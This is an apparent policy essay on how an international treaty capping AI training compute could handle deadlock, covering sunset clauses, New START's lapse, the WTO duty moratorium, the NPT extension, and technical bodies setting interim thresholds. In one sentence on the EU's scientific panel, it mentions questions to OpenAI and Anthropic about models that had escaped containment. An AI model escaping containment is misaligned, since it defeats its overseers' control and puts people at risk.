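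## Letting the limit expire unless it is renewed

A sunset clause ends the compute limit on a set date unless the parties renew it. If they deadlock, developers may train models of any size after that date. Under a schedule of cuts, by contrast, a limit remains even if the parties keep halting the cuts.

### The case for an end date

Governments often accept a temporary limit when they would refuse a permanent one. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained that when states cannot tell who will gain most from an agreement, a fixed term lets them see how it works and then renegotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she examined a random sample of treaties and found that fixed terms were common, and that states used them more often when they were less certain about the future. Governments negotiating a compute cap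 would be very uncertain, because none of them knows how much its companies would gain from larger training runs or how much harm other countries' models would do without the cap.

An end date also counteracts inertia. The EU's trigger has stayed at 10^25 FLOP partly because nobody has to justify it again. If it expired, the Commission would have to justify renewing it.

A temporary cap may also be easier to tighten. Dziuda and Loeper's model suggests that states have less reason to resist a cut that will expire by itself.

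### How earlier treaties end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on training compute should end. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a treaty, that some countries outside it could still develop advanced AI, and that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. It compares the exit terms of earlier treaties, most of which appear below.

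| Treaty | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, or later if no party gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference on extending it | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
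| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | No party has withdrawn |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | No party has withdrawn |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions by agreement | It expired in December 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | It expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew twice |

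These treaties either end on a set date or continue indefinitely, and they let dissatisfied states leave. None ends when a specified goal is achieved. A compute treaty could instead end its cap once certain progress has been made. Finke notes that Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as an established consensus that methods for controlling very advanced AI are effective, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

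Finke judges such conditions by four criteria, tentatively ranked in this order. First, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it reflects whether the parties have dealt with the risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by leaving a state a plausible way out if its own assessment changes. Third, it should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when the parties have met it. Fourth, it should have precedent in earlier treaties that used something similar successfully.

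| Condition for relaxing or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared international project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
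| Enough safety research and preparation for AI's effects on society | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, but the low grade for the accuracy of a time limit is hard to dispute, because reaching a calendar date is not evidence that large training runs have become safe.

### Preparing for the end date

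Finke also worries that developers who expect the cap to lapse will spend its last years preparing for larger runs. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, so its owner could exceed an expired cap of that size on the first day. Within about two months, it could match Grok 4's training run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency had tripled every year of a five-year cap, that run could produce a model that would have taken 1.2 x 10^29 FLOP to train when the treaty began.

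The treaty might therefore need to limit preparation as well, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. If the end date is known, every company also knows when to lobby its government.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, mainly to allow time to work out a better condition for raising the cap. During that period, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not accept them, the agreement would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years.

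Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would instead apply the limits from the start and set the conditions for relaxing them later. This seems sensible, since AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

But the two-year extension needs agreement among governments that have just failed to agree. A government that wants larger training runs can get them by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase. That would help in a deadlock only if the subset excluded the state causing it, and that state would probably be one of those the treaty most needed.

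Expiry also tends to shift the terms of a renewal toward the party that wants a looser cap. In the earlier two-state example, the cautious state wants a cap of 10^24 FLOP and the permissive state wants 10^26. Suppose that training runs would grow to 10^28 FLOP without a treaty. Both states would dislike that, but the cautious state would dislike it more. The Nash solution for equally skilled bargainers is then a renewed cap of 10^26, the permissive state's first choice, whereas it was 10^24 with a harsh fallback of 10^23.

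### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. It took effect in 2011 and nearly expired ten years later, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden then took office and, days before the treaty was due to expire, agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it for the full five years.

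The treaty permitted only one extension, so the two governments could not extend it again as the new end date of 5 February 2026 approached. They could only write a new treaty or promise informally to keep the limits.

By then, most of the treaty's verification had already stopped. According to *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year until the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. Russia still seems to have stayed close to the limits. American reports found no large-scale activity above them, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

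In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In January, Trump told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires" (quoted in The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*).

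On 5 February, the limits stopped being legally binding. The two sides were also no longer obliged to admit inspectors, exchange data, or refrain from interfering with each other's satellites and other monitoring, and they lost the commission in which they raised disputes.

The American government gave several reasons for not keeping the limits. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the limits would have bound only the United States. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected that the treaty did not address China's growing arsenal or Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Russia blames the United States for the lapse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament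 Monitor* (2026), Russia's stated aim was to preserve stability and gain time to negotiate a new framework.

Rubio's concern about verification was reasonable, because inspectors could not have checked whether Russia kept its promise. China's growing arsenal was a weaker reason to turn down a one-year offer. Pavel Podvig, who directs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times that Washington could have kept the limits for another year while it sought a deal with Beijing.

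### What the two governments have done since

Less than a week after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which Russia confirmed but American officials did not. The two countries agreed to resume high-level dialogue between their militaries, and the United States proposed wider talks that would include China.

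*Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a July article on a Russian state broadcaster's site, reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva had accused the United States of being ready to use its reserve capacity for warheads and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. The envoy conceded that the United States was not yet talking about directly adding warheads. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen closed missile tubes on submarines from March 2026.

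The United States also appears to be planning a larger role for tactical weapons. In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported that new guidance would embrace limited nuclear war. In September, its *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials had previewed a push for tactical weapons. New START never limited tactical weapons, so giving them a larger role would not have broken the treaty.

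By late September, a Kremlin spokesman was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable for the dialogue (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

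New START's end date did not produce a new treaty, although both governments had known it for five years. START I also expired before its successor took effect, but the two sides were already negotiating New START when the first treaty expired in 2009. An expiry date seems to give governments a reason to finish an agreement they already want, but New START's did little to make them want one.

Nuclear arsenals grow slowly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need many months to load extra warheads onto its submarines and years to reload 50 empty missile silos, although it could arm bombers within days or weeks. Those delays give the two governments some time to restore the limits. The parties to an AI treaty would have much less time to restore an expired compute cap if developers already had the chips to exceed it.

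### A trade rule that lapsed by accident

In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. That limit ended in March 2026, although most members wanted to keep it. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces how this happened.

The World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions was temporary from the beginning, and members had to renew it by consensus, usually at a ministerial conference about every two years. It lapsed after the Seattle conference in 1999 and again after Cancún in 2003, both times because governments had failed to agree on other matters. Members restored it in 2001 and 2004.

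At first, renewal cost governments little tariff revenue because people bought little online. As digital trade grew, several developing countries began to worry about the revenue they were giving up. Because any member could block a renewal, members also regularly used the promise as a bargaining chip in wider negotiations. In 2022, a group including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block it and relented only in the last days of the conference. That year's decision was the first with a sunset clause. The next, in 2024, set the promise to expire at the following conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention renewal.

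The United States went to the 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, hoping to make the ban on duties permanent, and later offered to accept an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year extension. India and South Africa had stopped insisting that the ban expire. The countries mainly disagreed about how long the ban should last, and it ended because nobody gave way.

The timing of the conference and the ban's link to another issue made a deal harder to reach. According to *MC14*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' account of the conference, negotiators had tied the ban to a WTO reform plan that also failed. Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave these conferences after about two days, before decisions are made, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). A treaty that lets a cap expire at the end of a particular meeting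 would risk the same problems.

The history also weakens the argument that renewal forces a review. After 28 years, members still disagreed about what the promise covered. Some thought it banned duties on the value of a downloaded film, while Indonesia thought it covered only the transmission. Governments had generally found it easier to renew the old wording than to resolve the disagreement.

So far, the lapse has probably done little damage. Duties on downloads are hard to collect, and the promise was never enforceable through WTO disputes. During the conference, 67 members agreed to start applying their own electronic commerce agreement, which permanently bans such duties among them. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio 2026) reports that the agreement needs 45 ratifications to take full effect and that its participants account for about 70% of world trade. Since 8 May, a separate group of 23, including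 the United States, has promised not to charge duties on one another's transmissions.

Restoring the wider ban has been harder. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the ban was still suspended after the October meeting described in Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. At the same meeting, the United States objected even to the WTO's director-general acting as official keeper of the 67-member agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

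A smaller agreement on duties works fairly well because companies in the 67 members gain from duty-free trade with one another, whatever other countries do. But states that renewed a compute cap only among themselves would still face the dangers of any models trained outside it, and their own developers would fall behind.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived its deadline

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had an end date, which its parties later removed. In the 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently on untested terms. They compromised on an initial term of 25 years, which Koremenos cites as an example of a fixed term that made an agreement possible.

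Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide, by majority, whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Ending the treaty immediately was not an option. On 11 May 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely without a formal vote because a majority clearly supported the extension.

In 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, states without nuclear weapons obtained promises from those that had them. The parties agreed to hold stronger reviews every five years, to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Because the parties had extended the treaty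 indefinitely, the states that wanted those promises kept could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

The table sets this decision beside the other renewals.

| Limit | Choices at the deadline | Whose agreement it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | An indefinite extension or further fixed periods | A majority of the parties | Continued indefinitely |
| New START, 2021 | An extension of up to five years | Both governments | Continued for five years |
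| New START, 2026 | A new treaty or an informal promise | Both governments | Lapsed |
| Ban on digital duties, 2026 | A new decision on any terms | Every WTO member | Lapsed |

Broad support helped get the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended in 1995. But the ban on digital duties also had broad support, and two members still blocked its renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's voting rule and list of choices probably explain much of the difference. A compute treaty could copy both by letting a majority choose between, say, two more years and five. However, the United States and China might not accept a majority vote on their own AI industries, and an extension that either could veto would be more like New START's.

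### Keeping inspections when the cap expires

New START's end date applied to its inspections and data exchanges as well as its limits. A compute treaty could instead let the cap expire while still requiring developers to report large training runs and admit inspectors. A government that disliked the cap could then let it lapse without losing information about what its rivals were training.

Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, told CFR that intelligence estimates widen when inspections stop. Commanders then plan for the worst and ask for more weapons. AI developers and their governments might respond similarly. If they cannot tell whether a rival is training a model with 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, they have reason to assume the larger figure and try to match it.

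Continued inspections would also make a later renewal easier. Elliott pointed out that experienced arms control staff used to train their successors and that this no longer happens. If the treaty body closed when the cap expired, it would lose its inspectors, its records of where chips were and its working relations with developers, and the parties would need time to rebuild them before they could enforce a new cap.

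In 2025 Russia offered the opposite arrangement, a limit without inspections. Experts disagree about whether it would have been worth having, and some told CFR that it would not. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites and other remote monitoring can verify a good deal, and American analysts noticed Russia's possible small excess in 2024 without inspectors. Satellites can watch missile silos, but they can't show how many operations a data centre used for one training run, so a compute limit without inspections would be much less useful.

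### Softening the expiry

Automatic short extensions, perhaps of six months each, would protect a cap from an accident like the one in Yaoundé while talks continued. The most important question is who can stop an extension. If either leading state can, the treaty still has a sunset clause, with more frequent deadlines. If both must agree, the cap may continue forever and become looser in effect as algorithms improve.

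A middle course is to allow a limited number of automatic extensions, perhaps four of six months each. Over those two years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would loosen the cap ninefold. To prevent this, the treaty could lower the cap by a factor of about 1.7 at each extension. The Quincy Institute, a think tank, proposed a less formal stopgap for New START, in which Trump and Putin would keep the existing caps while their governments negotiated. Unlike an automatic clause, this required both presidents to agree.

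Alternatively, the cap could tighten on the end date instead of disappearing. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might fall to 3.3 x 10^23, for example. Developers would then gain nothing by building up for the deadline, and a government that wanted larger runs would have to negotiate for them. This is effectively a penalty default, and it might drive a state out of the treaty. It would also lose much of a sunset clause's appeal, because a government that signed expecting its obligations to end after five years would instead face tighter ones.

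Under the third repair, training above 10^24 FLOP would become legal when the cap expires, but developers would have to report it in advance and admit inspectors. A state opposed to the cap loses less under this rule than under a stricter value, so it has less reason to leave. The drawback is that other states couldn't stop a dangerous training run, though they could use the notice period to press for a new limit.

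For a treaty between two powers that both insist on a veto, the most promising design is probably a five-year cap that is automatically extended up to four times, with small cuts, and then becomes a trigger. The duties to report and admit inspectors should have no end date. Drafters should also avoid allowing only one renewal, as New START did. Because of that limit, the two governments would have had to write a new treaty in 2026 even if both had wanted to keep the existing one.

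## Letting a technical body set an interim value

A treaty can also let a technical body set an interim value during a deadlock. A schedule of cuts commits the parties to a guess they made years earlier, whereas a technical body can look at how training methods have changed before it picks a number.

### The case for experts

Governments are slow even when they agree. Changes to shipping rules, for example, generally take 18 to 24 months to come into force. If training became three times as efficient each year, it would be five to nine times as efficient by then. A technical body with a permanent staff could respond within days. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the staff would also know more than most governments, because developers would have to hand over their code and data before every training run above 10^22 FLOP. The body could test the finished models to see whether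 the thresholds needed revising. Governments could still confirm, change or cancel the value it set.

Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla tentatively favoured ongoing assessment by a permanent body in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's earlier paper and does not represent the Commission's position. It compares ongoing assessment with reviews at fixed intervals and with a threshold tied to the largest training run. It prefers ongoing assessment because occasional reviews can miss a trend, while permanent staff build up expertise and can work with regulators abroad. Developers can also time their projects around a fixed review date.

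The study concerns the trigger in the EU's AI Act, which Erben and the others think should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They therefore expect the trigger to rise as training runs grow, and would lower it only as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models. A body in charge of a cap would mostly have to lower it, so the study is better evidence for having a permanent body than for what that body should do with a cap.

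### The emergency power in the draft treaty

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues creates an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. An urgent change to a threshold would work as follows:

1. The Director-General concludes that leaving the threshold alone poses a security risk.
2. The Director-General changes it immediately, without asking the Council. The same power covers the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research.
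3. The change applies for thirty days.
4. After that, it lapses unless the Council approves it, and each member of the Council has a veto.

The draft treats ordinary changes differently. The technical body may make them "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that they stand unless the Council vetoes them. On that reading, if the Council never met, an ordinary cut would stay in force but an urgent one would lapse. The treaty should state for both kinds of change whether the Council's silence counts as approval.

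The draft also leaves open how large an urgent change may be and whether the Director-General may repeat it on the thirty-first day. Repeated changes could extend a temporary cut indefinitely. Nor does the draft specify whether a Council member may veto the change before then, so a cut might end within hours of taking effect.

### What happens after thirty days

Suppose researchers discover a training method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer did. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then permit training that used to take 7.2 x 10^24. The Director-General therefore lowers the cap to 1.4 x 10^23. One of the two governments wants to keep the lower cap, but the other vetoes it. After thirty days the cap returns to 10^24, even though the new method still reduces the computation needed by the same factor.

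Developers who wanted the higher cap would have lost a month, which is a small loss because *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the typical training run at two to six months.

The emergency power therefore has little effect on the bargaining. Both governments know that the old cap will return if they disagree, so they compare every offer with 10^24. If the interim value instead applied until the Council replaced it, they would compare every offer with 1.4 x 10^23, and the government that wanted larger runs would have to negotiate for them. The Council could overrule the experts by consensus under either rule.

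Thirty days gives time to check the evidence and to talk. That period suits a sudden discovery much better than gradual progress, which amounts to little in a month.

As another safeguard, the draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve any run above the trigger. After the emergency cap had lapsed, a cautious government could still block runs between 1.4 x 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP one at a time. The other government could retaliate by refusing runs that nobody considered dangerous, but at least neither government could approve a run alone.

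This safeguard does not help below the trigger. Suppose the Director-General had also lowered the trigger from 10^22 to 1.4 x 10^21 FLOP and the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from sixteen H100 chips to eight. Once those changes lapsed, developers could use the new method in runs they did not have to report, on chips inspectors did not monitor. A deadlock would therefore damage the lower thresholds most, though the cap is likely to attract more attention.

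Another draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a single party less power to veto changes. Article XIV lets a technical secretariat change definitions and methods with a majority vote of an Executive Council. Three members of a five-member council could therefore keep a lower threshold even if a fourth objected. If the council had only two members, a majority would require both, so the rule would help only if the United States and China let other states vote.

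### The European Commission's power to change its threshold

The EU has a slower procedure that is harder to block. The European Commission's *Article 97* page gives the rules for delegated acts, which the Commission can use to amend parts of the AI Act, including the compute threshold. The Commission first consults experts named by each member state. It then adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

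No single government can stop the change, because under the EU's founding treaties the Council needs a qualified majority to object and Parliament needs a majority of all its members. Either institution can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but this does not undo changes already in force. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

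So if the governments do nothing, the EU's new number takes effect, while an urgent change under the draft treaty lapses. But the EU's procedure is too slow for an emergency. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 during the objection period. A treaty could combine the two approaches by making a change apply immediately and stay in force unless enough parties object.

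The Commission has not yet used this power to change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

Since June 2026, the Commission has also had a scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, nuclear and other risks as the subjects discussed on 23 November, but not the threshold. The panel had urgent work, including questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. Still, the threshold has not changed, even though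 the EU has the experts and legal power to change it and no government has a veto. A treaty should therefore require its technical body to publish a decision by a fixed date each year, even if the decision is to keep the threshold the same.

### Interim decisions on fish, drugs and crops

The closest precedent comes from fishing. The EU and the United Kingdom share many fish stocks and negotiate a catch limit for each one every year. If they have not agreed by 20 December, Article 499 of their Trade and Cooperation Agreement requires each side to set a provisional limit at the level advised by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. The provisional limit applies from 1 January until they reach a deal.

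ICES publishes advice but has no power over either side. The agreement makes that advice the default. An AI treaty could work the same way, with a scientific body publishing a figure every year that would become binding only if the parties failed to agree on another.

The two sides have seldom had to rely on the rule for long. The trade agreement came too late for them to set the 2021 limits in the usual way, so they settled those only in June, after months of temporary quotas based largely on the previous year's. They agreed on the limits for each year from 2022 to 2025 in the December before. The default may have helped, but both sides also wanted their fleets to know the limits by January. The negotiated limits have often been higher than scientists advised, so a strict default does not guarantee a strict deal when both sides want a looser one.

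Article 499 also makes an exception where ICES advises catching nothing at all, or where boats catch a vulnerable species along with others. In those cases, the provisional limit follows guidelines that the EU and the UK must agree on. This weakens the automatic rule in the cases where following the advice would hurt fishers most. Drafters of a compute treaty would face pressure for similar exceptions, perhaps for military or medical models, and should settle the terms in the treaty rather than leave them to a later agreement.

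Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require every party to apply strict controls to a possibly dangerous new drug before the World Health Organization (WHO) has finished assessing it. A government or the WHO must first report the drug, and the controls last until the Commission makes a final decision, for which it needs the WHO's assessment. The Commission's members are governments, so governments decide on the interim controls before the experts give their assessment. They appear to have used this power rarely.

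The convention also handles appeals well. When the Commission adds a drug to the permanent lists, a state has 90 days to ask for a review, but the controls stay in force in the meantime. At the WTO, by contrast, a losing government can suspend a ruling by appealing.

The EU's approval of genetically modified crops is an example of governments routinely leaving a decision to another body. The EU's food safety agency assesses each crop, the European Commission proposes a decision, and national governments vote on it. They have rarely reached a qualified majority for or against. If a second vote, in an appeal committee, is also inconclusive, the Commission may decide alone. It has regularly approved the crops, mostly for import as food and animal feed.

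This procedure produces decisions, but they have not gained much acceptance. The Commission acknowledged in 2015 that what was meant to be an exception had become the norm. Parliament has passed dozens of non-binding resolutions against individual approvals. A 2015 law let governments ban growing approved crops on their territory, and more than half of them did.

| System | Who sets the value or rule | When it applies | If governments cannot agree |
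|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty, urgent change | The Director-General | Immediately | The old number returns after thirty days |
| EU AI Act threshold | The European Commission | Usually after three to six months | The new number takes effect, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU–UK catch limits | Each side, following scientific advice | From 1 January | The advised limit stays, with exceptions |
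| 1961 drug convention | A commission of governments | When the parties receive notice | Provisional control stays until a final decision |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | The European Commission | After two inconclusive votes | The Commission's decision stands |

In every system except the draft treaty, the interim or new rule stays in place when governments disagree. These precedents involve less military rivalry than AI does, but they suggest that states sometimes accept such rules when the subject is narrow and the procedure is clear in advance.

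### How long the value lasts and which way it can move

An interim value for a compute threshold should probably last until the parties replace it and be recalculated every year, as in the fisheries agreement. Any fixed end date would again raise the question of what applies afterwards. If the United States and China insisted on an end date, six months would be more useful than thirty days. The treaty could then at least require a government that rejected the value to veto it openly and give reasons, whereas under the draft it only has to wait for the value to expire.

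The technical body can do more harm by raising a cap too far than by lowering it unnecessarily. An unnecessary cut delays developers by some months, but an excessive increase may let somebody train a dangerous model and copy it so widely that the copies can't all be recovered. That is a good reason to let cuts apply immediately and to require notice for increases.

But governments would be wary of giving any power to a body that could only tighten the threshold, just as they resist cuts they cannot reverse. A fair compromise is to let the body lower or raise the cap, but never above the last number the parties agreed on. It could then undo its own mistakes without loosening the treaty. It could have more freedom to raise a trigger, because raising a trigger too far would lose information rather than allow a model that should be prohibited.

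The treaty would also need a rule for training runs already under way when an immediate cut takes effect. If it let them finish under the cap in force when inspectors approved them, as a schedule might, it could exempt the run that caused the alarm. It could instead pause them. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a pause wastes chip time but not the training already done.

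Developers need more warning of routine changes. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds and setting a minimum period between adjustments. These measures would let developers plan ahead and need not restrict the emergency power.

### What evidence should bind the body

ICES can give a provisional catch limit for each stock because governments have spent decades agreeing on how to assess fish. No comparable method exists for assessing algorithmic progress, and the forecasts available to a technical body can be nearly useless. For example, *Training Compute Thresholds* projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007.

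A strict formula would limit the body's discretion, but it might soon measure the wrong thing. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before developers began training models specifically to reason. But if the body had complete discretion, any government that disliked a number could blame the body's judgement.

The treaty could instead prescribe a test. When the body suspected a breakthrough, it would train one model with the old method and another with the new one, and measure how much less computation the new method needed for the same result. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about three hours, so dozens of runs would fit into a week. The body could then lower the cap by no more than the measured gain. The treaty should allow a margin above that, because a small test might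 understate the gain at larger scales, as the research on the transformer suggests.

The test should also ignore small differences. The two standard estimates of a model's training computation, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model and its data, can differ by a factor of two when some details are missing. Inspectors might be unable to tell whether a developer had respected a cut smaller than that.

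### Capture and strategic disclosure

Critics could reasonably expect the companies that a technical body regulates to influence it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so the body would have to hire many of its staff from developers, and some would hope to return. It would also depend on developers for information. Erben and colleagues had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal discussions with AI company employees, because most companies publish little about how they train their models.

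Developers could exploit that dependence. A company that had found a more efficient method would have a reason to hide it to keep the cap where it was. A company that had already trained its best models might exaggerate a discovery to get the cap lowered and hold back its rivals. Under a trigger designed to cover only the largest models, a company might publicise a very large planned run to raise the threshold and free its other models from supervision. *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that ongoing assessment is vulnerable to this, since a developer can influence the threshold by disclosing a capability without deploying it.

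These problems are more a reason to give the body its own chips and inspectors than a reason to do without it. Governments negotiating a threshold directly would depend on the same companies and would usually know less than the body. The test described above would expose an exaggerated discovery. It would be harder to prevent a developer from hiding a discovery, especially one made in runs too small to report, but the draft lets the technical body refuse a larger run when a developer withholds its data. In the EU, by contrast, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

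The Director-General may find governments harder to resist than companies. In the draft, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Its members also fund the regular budget. A Director-General who hoped for a second term would hesitate to lower a threshold against the wishes of either government. A single, longer term would remove that incentive. The treaty also needs a rule that keeps the Director-General in office until a successor takes over. Otherwise, either government could disable the emergency power by blocking an appointment, as the United States did at the WTO.

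The Director-General could set the value for the first thirty days, since one person can act quickly. But one person is also easy to pressure, so a panel of scientists from several countries, appointed in a personal capacity, would then have to confirm the value. The panel could decide by majority, so that a government would gain little by pressuring one member.

### Who consented to the number?

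Even an honest and competent body would be making a political choice. Experts can measure how much more efficient training has become, but they cannot determine how much risk a country should accept in exchange for better medicine or a stronger military. Scher and colleagues cite the danger of "overzealous actors" who impose misguided restrictions as a reason for careful review. Their thirty-day limit guards against such people, but it also helps a government that merely prefers the old threshold.

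A treaty could specify a range of interim values, so that a legislature approves all of them when it ratifies the treaty. For example, the treaty might set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and let the technical body choose an interim value no lower than 10^23. In the transformer example, a cut to 1.4 x 10^23 would fall inside that range. After a larger breakthrough, the body could lower the cap only to 10^23, and the governments would have to decide on any further cut.

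Secrecy is a further difficulty, which fisheries scientists do not face. To justify a cut, the body would have to show that a new method reduced the compute needed for training, but publishing the method could help people evade the treaty. Under the draft, the body can share detailed test results with parties or the public only if the Director-General considers this potentially necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. For an interim cut, the body should at least let scientists from the leading governments repeat the test under supervision, though the public would still have to take much of the evidence on trust.

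*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the EU had backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body of experts to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation. Monitoring is a much smaller power than changing a cap, but a monitoring body could start publishing yearly estimates of algorithmic progress before any treaty existed. If governments came to trust those estimates, a later treaty could base its interim value on them.

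## Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A relative threshold moves without a vote or a committee, because the treaty sets it at a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far. If the fraction is one-tenth and the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 x 10^25 FLOP. When somebody trains a model with 2.5 x 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP, even if the parties are deadlocked.

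Heim and Koessler described this option in 2024, but treaty proposals have not adopted it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify thresholds, all as fixed numbers, with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### A steady number of models to supervise

A relative threshold makes the most sense for a trigger, because supervision takes staff. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

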